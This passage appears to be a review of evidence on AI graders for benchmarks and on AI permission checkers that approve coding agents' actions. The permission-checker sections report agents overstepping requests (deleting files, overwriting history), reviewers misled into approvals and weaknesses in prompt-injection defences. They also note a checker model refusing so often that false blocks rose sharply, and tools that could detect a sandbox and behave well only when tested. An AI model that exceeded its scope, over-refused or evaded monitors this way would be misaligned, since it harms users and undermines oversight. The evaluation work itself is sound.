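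Leaving out ties also hid large differences between judges. The researchers tested three judges on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. The researchers had asked each judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a changed verdict as a tie, so leaving out ties removed the cases where a judge was inconsistent.

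Zheng and colleagues measured this position bias using pairs of similar answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and in 30% of cases it chose whichever answer came first. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which made the answer longer but no better. GPT-4 preferred the padded version twice, while Claude and GPT-3.5 each preferred it 21 times. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only three when it first solved the problem separately and then graded against its own solution.

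When people who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its reasoning, they found it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. The reasoning may have pointed out things they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive. The study can't show which, because most of the questions had no known right answer. It also included little about safety, so it is weak support for using an AI judge to decide whether an answer is harmful.

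### Content moderation: GPT-4 and two groups of moderators

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) proposed that GPT-4 could apply a platform's rules more consistently than people and reduce the need for human moderators. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4's labels were about as good as those of moderators with light training but worse than those of experienced ones, according to McKay's *OpenAI Proposes Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation*. The experienced moderators did better in every area tested, though often not by much, according to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*.

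Comparing GPT-4 with two groups of people was a strength, because with only the first group, OpenAI could have claimed that GPT-4 matched human moderators. The choice of people can matter far more than it did here. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers.

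The text of OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many items the comparison covered, how often the moderators agreed with one another, or how GPT-4's errors divided between misses and false alarms. It is also unclear whether the items were held out from the process used to refine the policy. In that process, policy experts and GPT-4 label the same small set of examples, and the experts clarify the policy wherever the labels differ, repeating this until they are satisfied. This is a sensible way to improve a policy, but GPT-4 uses the policy as its instructions, so agreement on those examples is not a held-out result. A fair test would use held-out items and give the human moderators the clarified policy too.

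An independent study, *Watch Your Language* (2024), compared the decisions of an older model, GPT-3.5, with those of Reddit moderators. On a film forum, the model's accuracy was 82% and its precision was 95%, meaning that moderators had removed 95% of the comments it flagged. The paper describes this as near human performance. However, if moderators had removed half of the comments in the test, these figures would mean that the model missed about a third of the comments they removed.

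### Medical advice: HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has much better evidence for its grader. The benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). A typical criterion might require an answer to recommend emergency care. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer gains or loses points accordingly.

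OpenAI claimed that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data behind this claim, which consists of 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion. Most cases had verdicts from two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

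The statistic was macro F1. An F1 score combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that it marks as met. Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for "not met". It suits these data because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709.

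OpenAI also compared GPT-4.1 with individual physicians within each of the benchmark's seven themes. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician in five themes, ranked in the top half of physicians in six, and was never in the bottom third. These separate results are more informative than one overall figure, but the human standard was weak in some areas where mistakes could be serious. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 26% of cases about emergency referrals, compared with 19% of cases about how cautiously to word an answer.

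Some of this disagreement between physicians may be avoidable. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary context, but no higher than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer test cases might therefore help physicians agree more often, and a grader that matches them now might no longer do so.

The check also covered only 34 general criteria, which physicians had agreed on as a group. Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, and a grader can behave differently on those. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced the GPT-4.1 grader with Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, which gave scores 6.4 points lower on the general criteria but was more lenient on the specific ones. On OpenAI's physician ratings, Gemma had a macro F1 of 0.698, against 0.672 for physicians compared with their colleagues, so it would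 count as a match by OpenAI's check.

A Japanese re-evaluation had less favourable results. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. Two physicians judged an answer to each, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The resulting 997 final verdicts were used to test nine grader settings, five of which are in the table below. The last column shows the gap between the grader's score for a whole answer and the score based on the final verdicts, where 1 is full marks.

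| Grader | Macro F1 | Average error in score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0.851 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.847 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without reasoning | 0.824 | −0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −0.22 |

Measured against the final verdicts, every grader scored below both physicians, who had macro F1 scores of 0.858 and 0.898. This comparison favours the physicians, because their own judgements helped to determine the verdicts. Every grader did score above 0.756, the physicians' macro F1 with each other, but that comparison favours the graders. Both biases also arise when the reference is a majority vote. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that pooled human labels often make AI judges appear to match or surpass people when the people disagree.

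All nine settings were too strict on average. GPT-6.1-Sol beat the physicians' 0.756 on single criteria but scored whole answers 0.22 too low, enough to make a good model look mediocre. Hisada and colleagues also ran a small English check on 52 conversations that OpenAI's physicians had rated. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 and the physicians 0.728. HealthBench graders therefore seem close to physicians, but whether they are slightly better or worse depends on the sample and comparison method.

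None of these figures shows whether the criteria are right, and a grader that applies flawed criteria perfectly can still produce a meaningless score. One HealthBench criterion awarded ten points for "incorrectly" telling a user that a herbal mix can't definitely cure migraines, though that advice is correct. In another conversation, an answer could both gain seven points and lose ten for the same suggestion about splitting or skipping antidepressant doses.

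### Professional work: GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks such as writing a legal memo or building a spreadsheet. OpenAI had experienced professionals compare unlabeled work from a model and a human expert. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so to save time and money, OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

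The claim was that the grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, only 5% below the 71% agreement between experts. The exact figures were 65.7% and 70.8%. For each piece of work, a rater gives 1 if the model's version is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two ratings is

1 − |H − A|,

where H is the expert's rating and A is the grader's or another expert's. A tie therefore counts as half right when the other rater chose a winner. This makes the scale rather generous. If experts called a tie 20% of the time, a grader that always answered "tie" would score 60%. Compared with the 50% that such a grader would get if experts never called a tie, the real grader's lead is about three-quarters of the experts' lead.

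OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks in the public test set because the grader often could not grade them or was likely to grade them badly. Some required internet access or programming languages other than Python. Excluding them probably made little difference to the average, but anyone using the grader would still need people to grade such tasks. The published confidence intervals account for variation between ratings of the same work, but not for how the result might change with different tasks.

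OpenAI still recommends human grading and doesn't consider the grader "a full substitute" for experts. It disclosed that the grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's own more capable models, and suggested that the grader's bias toward output like its own might be the reason. Those models are some of the most important to grade correctly for a company that wants to measure progress.

Nobody seems to have re-evaluated this grader in 2026, but *MKA* (2026) uses GDPval's agreement measure to test another grader of professional work, which marks criteria as pass or fail. That grader agreed with people on 96.2% of verdicts, while people agreed with one another on 99.8%. The paper describes this as matching 96.4% of human agreement, but the grader also disagreed with people 19 times as often as people disagreed with one another (3.8% against 0.2%).

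### Good agreement, wrong ranking

A grader can match the average expert on single criteria and still rank the best systems incorrectly. Suppose that, according to experts, system A meets 80% of the criteria, system B 78% and system C 50%. A grader agrees with the experts on 90% of the criteria for each system, but its mistakes fall differently:

| | Experts' score | Grader too strict | Grader too lenient | Grader's score |
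|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 7% | 3% | 76% |
| System B | 78% | 4% | 6% | 80% |
| System C | 50% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

The grader correctly ranks C last but reverses A and B. More test questions won't correct the order, because the grader is consistently biased towards B, perhaps because of its style. A benchmark with many weak systems can hide this problem, since most pairs of systems are then easy to order.

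*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) compared rankings of search systems based on human labels with rankings based on GPT-4's labels. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For 59 systems entered in a 2020 competition, τ was 0.85 on one standard measure of search quality, but fell to 0.70 when mistakes near the top counted more. On another measure, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

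GPT-4's labels also produced significant differences between many pairs of systems that did not differ significantly under human labels. Even with equal numbers of queries, this happened for 36–72% of such pairs, depending on the year and the measure. Otero and colleagues call these false positives, but some may be real differences that the human labels missed. People and GPT-4 also labelled different queries, which might explain part of the change in ranking. Having people label both sets of queries would show how much of the change came from GPT-4's labels.

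Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoided this problem by using the same items for people and judges. They had five models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with a user's vote, and used the results to rank nine systems. There are 36 ways to pair nine systems, and the judges ordered some of these pairs differently from the voters:

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Pairs ordered differently |
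|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 |

The larger Claude models agreed with the voters less than the small one did, but this doesn't show that their verdicts were worse. The two best judges had low kappas but still reached the voters' conclusion on 22 of the 23 pairs where voters had a significant preference. Scattered disagreements on single items can cancel out across many comparisons, so the level of agreement on single items doesn't prove a ranking right or wrong. Evaluators who want to use a grader for rankings need to compare its rankings directly with human ones, especially among the top few systems.

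### Graders that age

The evidence for a grader also comes from one generation of models and may not hold for the next, partly because the mix of answers changes. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. If developers replace the weak models in a comparison with strong ones, agreement will fall even if the grader stays the same.

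Agreement between AI judges and users may have fallen on Chatbot Arena. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with 87% of users' votes, excluding ties. Han and Kim cite a 2026 analysis by the Arena team, in which twelve newer models judged 1,460 comparisons. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time. The two studies may have treated ties differently, and one user's vote is a noisy standard, but the 87% figure is no longer a safe guide to how often a judge will agree with users.

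Harder comparisons can also expose a judge's lack of knowledge. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on difficult pairs of answers in which one was objectively correct. A judge built on GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, chose correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Current models would probably do much better on those pairs, but they also have to grade much stronger answers.

Judges trained on examples can also become outdated as the models they grade improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained small judges on answers from older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On mathematics problems, every judge did worse on the newer answers. Those answers might have been harder to judge, so the researchers also trained judges on newer answers and compared both kinds on the same test. The updated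 judges were up to 7.6 percentage points more accurate, which shows that the outdated training examples were part of the problem. On the older answers, the updated judges did nearly as well as the old ones, and sometimes better.

A grader that passes a test on human work may fail it on AI work. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini passed the test by Calderon and colleagues on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by AI. The study had too few reviewers to establish the difference firmly, but the result is still a good reason to check a grader on the kind of work it will mark. The 27 graders that Han and colleagues approved, for instance, had marked answers from only four models, all of the Llama 3.1 and Mixtral generation.

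Replacing the grader with a newer one also requires a fresh check. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a health benchmark, WellnessBench, on which changing the grader moved the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. A developer who changed graders between two releases could mistake such a shift for progress. Having both graders mark the same answers would reveal the shift, but subtracting a constant may not correct it, since Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on some HealthBench criteria and more lenient on others.

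The best safeguard is to collect new expert ratings for each generation of models and use them to correct the grader's scores through prediction-powered inference. But Dorner and colleagues (cited in Han and Kim) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. A developer that grades its newest model with an older one may therefore still need many of the expert ratings the grader was supposed to replace.

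## What has been shown when an AI approves an agent's actions in place of the user?

When a model approves an agent's actions, its mistakes take effect at once, and some, such as allowing a password to leak, are irreversible, whereas evaluators can correct a wrong grade later. Anthropic and OpenAI both began offering this kind of approval in 2026. Most published tests measure how many dangerous actions the model catches, and only a few compare it with people.

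### From permission prompts to permission checkers

A coding agent works in a loop. It proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command, sees the result and proposes the next one. A permission prompt interrupts the loop to show the user the proposed action and ask whether to go ahead. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users can also write rules that always allow certain commands, or turn the prompts off.

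Claude Code's permission checker, auto mode, replaces most of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three ways of handling an action:

1. Reading and searching files never needs review. Commands that the user's own rules allow also run, unless the rule is so broad that it would allow almost any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
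3. A model reviews everything else. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. This makes it harder for the agent, or for someone who plants text in a file, to manipulate the model into approving something. But the model may also lack information about who owns a job that the agent wants to cancel.

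When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

Codex starts in a sandbox and needs approval only to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the same actions still need approval, but from an AI instead of the user. Unlike Anthropic's checker, this reviewer sees the output of earlier commands and can look things up itself, though it rarely does.

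### Approval fatigue

Both companies argue that permission prompts protect users less than they seem to, because people who see too many stop reading them. This is called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself that users are inattentive. If 99% of the proposed actions were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it reviews, and fatigue does not explain that rate.

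By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off, so the alternative to a permission checker in those sessions was no review.

People also admit that they don't read the prompts. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of 16 participants said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on review because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information.

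*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, examined 11,429 reviews made over several months by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code became about a fifth less common as reviewers gained experience. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

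The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their code was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Even the experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions. They were reviewing finished code, so the findings may not apply to people who see a one-line command in the middle of other work.

Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will do.

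### What OpenAI reported about Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

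The researchers estimated how often the reviewer wrongly refuses actions by running it on actions that OpenAI's staff had approved in March 2026. It approved 99.1% of them, so its false-alarm rate was 0.9% if every staff approval was correct. But some of the refusals may have been correct, since people who approve prompts out of habit will approve some bad actions.

Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions for a safety test, so the researchers mostly used synthetic ones:

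| Test | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes too far, for example by deleting data or weakening security | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection, three kinds of attack | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Prompt injection, all kinds of attack | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The headline result for prompt injection is that the reviewer caught 99.3% of attacks, counting only those that ran an attacker's code, stole secrets or uploaded data to an outside site. A footnote gives the rate for all kinds of attack, which include destructive deletion and tampering with data, as 90.2%. Adding these other kinds raises the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%, or 14 times as high. If they made up two-fifths of the cases, the reviewer caught about 77% of those added cases.

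Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed these cases because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. They may well be right, in which case it would be better to remove the minor cases from the test under a rule fixed in advance and report one figure for the rest. Readers now have to choose between a figure that leaves out whole kinds of attack and one that counts some reasonable approvals as misses.

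The MonitoringBench result is also easier to achieve than it looks, because refusing at least one action in a session counts as a catch, even if the reviewer refuses a harmless step and then allows the harmful one.

None of the safety tests included people, so they can't show whether the reviewer catches more or fewer dangerous actions than users do, and OpenAI doesn't claim they can. OpenAI says Auto-review catches many of the actions people would want stopped and is a safer default than turning approval off. The researchers report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that it doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look routine or do its damage inside the sandbox.

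A later incident fits the claim that Auto-review is better than nothing. In July, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review. However, these few reports don't establish how often files were deleted with full access or with Auto-review.

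### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic made a much stronger claim in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default for several subscription plans. It reported that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Only two of those measures compared auto mode with people, and the attack tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs were not among them.

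In the main comparison, a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured, and they worked in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also had auto mode judge the same commands.

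The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them blocked, which is enough to rebuild the full table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Because both reviewers judged the same commands, the right analysis is a paired test, usually McNemar's. It excludes the 247 commands on which they gave the same verdict, since these don't favour either reviewer. On the remaining 806, two equally good reviewers should each give the better verdict about 403 times. The actual split was 800 to 6, which chance could not plausibly produce.

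The miss rate was 86.4% for the testers and 11.0% for auto mode, a difference of 75 percentage points. If the commands were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about three points either way. The announcement doesn't state how many different commands the study used. If there were only 20 or so, auto mode's miss rate would be much less certain, but only a very unusual choice of commands would remove a gap this large.

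Auto mode and the testers agreed on only 23% of the commands, so auto mode would have failed a test of agreement with people. Comparing both with the known correct verdicts showed that most of the disagreements were the testers' mistakes.

Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

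The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, especially if the vendor chose at random when to insert the command, but the announcement doesn't say whether it did. Fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the gap, though, because even testers early in a session missed about 83% of the commands. They may already have had a habit of approving, or they may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

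### How far the testers' result can be taken

The study is good evidence that people who click through prompts often miss blatant dangers and that auto mode usually catches them. It is much weaker evidence about the dangerous actions that agents take in ordinary work.

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and because the vendor inserted them, they presumably had little to do with what the tester had asked for. Commands unrelated to the task don't test whether a checker can tell what the user has agreed to, and real mistakes often look like part of the task. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real cases from employees' sessions in which Claude had gone too far. The checker missed 17% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed the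 action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The 52 real cases can't be used to estimate a human miss rate either. Anthropic found them partly by looking for actions that an employee had refused, so people had already caught some of them.

The test environment probably made the testers perform worse than developers would on their own projects, because a tester loses nothing by approving a command that deletes a fake database. But the testers also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. Nobody has measured either effect.

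The study also has no published false-alarm rate. In the March tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but that was an earlier version on different work. Each tester in the study answered many ordinary prompts as well as the dangerous one. If the vendor kept those answers, Anthropic could calculate how often the testers blocked harmless actions and then run auto mode on the same actions.

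Finally, the study's only human comparators were paid testers working through a series of prompts. It didn't include developers who know the project and read every command. Anthropic itself wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action, and in August it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

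Human reviewers can do far better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

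One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. Another 44 saw only the ten actions that a model, Claude Sonnet 5, had referred to them:

| | People decide everything | A model refers cases to people |
|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the request that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Requested actions that were completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 |

The groups differ little, but the study wasn't designed to show whether they are equivalent. The model referred all seven excessive actions to the users, and those that went ahead did so because a person approved them. If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions the users had requested.

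The task in this study was easier in some ways than the one Anthropic's testers faced. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were for excessive actions. The actions were also milder, and some approvals may reflect a change of mind. For example, most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they might have been glad of in real life. These differences mean the 59.6% and the 13.6% can't be compared directly, but together they show how much a human baseline depends on what people see and how often.

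### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison with people used real work from May and June 2026. The company took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session on how much harm the agent had done, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

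Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other level of harm that Anthropic checked.

This comparison measures outcomes, which is what matters most, and it avoids the artificial setting of the tester study. But the percentages refer to flagged sessions only, and the result for all sessions depends on how often each mode gets flagged. Suppose that there were 100,000 sessions in each mode and that the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones:

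| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Auto mode would then have led to slightly more harm, despite the lower percentage. This would happen whenever auto mode sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. There's no particular reason to think they were, but the announcement doesn't give the flagging rates, which would settle the question.

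Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic advised people to review changes to production systems themselves, and anyone who followed that advice would have put their highest-stakes sessions in the manual group. Session length could bias the comparison in the other direction. Auto mode lets the agent run for longer, so each session probably contains more actions and more chances for harm, which makes the 2.4% more impressive.

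The grading may also favor auto mode. If the grader comes from the same model family as the permission checker, it may overlook the same dangers and miss some harm that auto mode let through, while noticing human approvers' mistakes more easily. Having people grade a random sample from both groups, without knowing which mode was used, would show how large this effect is.

A randomised rollout would have removed most of these doubts. When Anthropic changed the default in August, it could have delayed the change for a random tenth of accounts and compared serious incidents across all the sessions in each group.

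### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Independent tests of permission checkers have produced much worse figures than the companies' own. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported the first such test. It used 128 requests for routine system maintenance, each deliberately unclear about something, such as which targets the agent could touch. Claude Code proposed 253 actions that would change something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that went too far.

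Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the checker. They were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When the agent lacked the usual tool for a job, it often got the same effect by editing a file. Among the 160 actions it did review, the checker still missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the 17% Anthropic reported, because they deliberately made the requests in their own study ambiguous.

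In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). An action counted as out of scope if it affected anything the benchmark's reference answer didn't allow the agent to change. The middle columns below show how the checkers did. The last two show the results after the researchers resubmitted the same actions with one sentence added to each request, stating what the agent could change.

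| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Approved, limits stated | Blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Claude Code's checker, for example, blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones.

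The checkers approved out-of-scope actions because they lacked the information they needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the reference answer, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this restriction. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. When the restriction was added to the request, the checker blocked the same action.

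Whether the first verdict was a mistake is debatable. A cautious reviewer might have asked whose files the user meant. But a reviewer that stopped every action for which the user had left a limit unstated would stop the agent constantly, and almost all the cases in the benchmark are of this kind.

Stronger models didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one when the researchers substituted Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused to answer whenever the checker prompted it to reason about a case, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 harmless actions from another benchmark, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

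Stating the limits in the requests reduced the checkers' errors but didn't eliminate them. In tests that used the same procedure with nine models, the average miss rate fell from 58% to 9% when the requests included the limits, and to 2% when the checkers could also read the output of earlier commands. That output can matter because a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, so a checker that sees nothing else can't tell whose job it is. Claude Code's checker isn't shown the output of earlier commands, as a protection against planted instructions, so including it could reduce misses but make the checker easier to manipulate.

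Codex had a different problem. In one run with the limits stated, its reviewer identified 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. That may be close to what OpenAI intended, since it built Auto-review to stop serious or irreversible harm. The researchers also had it review commands inside the sandbox, which it doesn't normally do. The 93% therefore shouldn't be taken as its miss rate in everyday use.

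Clear limits helped the agents even more than they helped the checkers. When the researchers reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, the three agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 attempts. A user who wants to prevent this kind of mistake might therefore gain more from writing a clearer request than from choosing a better reviewer.

### Why 89% caught and 54% missed can both be true

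Auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands in Anthropic's study and 54% of the out-of-scope actions in the test by Yang and colleagues. A checker can easily do well on the first and poorly on the second, because the planted commands were dangerous no matter who had asked for them, while most of the out-of-scope actions were wrong only because they broke a rule that the checker was not given.

Auto mode's overall miss rate then depends on how common each kind of bad action is. If a tenth of the bad actions in real use resembled the out-of-scope ones, it would miss about 15%. If half did, it would miss about 33%. Nobody has published the real proportion. The figures for Claude Code are also rough. Thirteen misses in 24 is consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 72%, and when the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, the checker missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

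Neither of these independent tests included people, so neither shows that people would do better. Users do have one clear advantage in such cases, since they know which files are theirs and what they meant by the request. Anthropic's testers weren't working on their own projects, so the company's study couldn't measure how much this knowledge helps. But it helps only if the user reads the prompt, and a user who has approved the last 50 without looking may well approve the deletion of a colleague's files. The next step would be to show the benchmark's actions to people who had set the tasks themselves, at the end of a normal run of prompts, and compare their two error rates with the checker's.

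Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to have published replies to either test, but both had already acknowledged that their checkers can make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published when the feature launched in March, warned that the checker might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if it had too little information about the environment. OpenAI tells users that Auto-review can make mistakes and should complement a well-designed sandbox, not replace it. These warnings are accurate but much less prominent than the 89% figure.

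### Harm that the command doesn't show

Sometimes neither a person nor a model can judge an action from the prompt. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes. If that file also lists the source code, the command deletes the user's work.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no approval system and in 62.7% with auto mode. Auto mode also blocked the command in 3.9% of the harmless twins.

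The researchers then replaced auto mode's checker with their own system, Caper. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, gives a model a short report of what changed, and undoes the command if the model rejects it. Harm fell to 6.9% of the dangerous tasks, and Caper blocked 2.0% of the twins. Both systems used the same model to make decisions, so the improvement came from better information.

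That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, not the Claude model that auto mode normally uses, and the agent wasn't Claude either. The 62.7% therefore doesn't measure the product Anthropic's customers use. Wu and colleagues also note that a tool could detect the isolated copy and behave well until it was running outside it.

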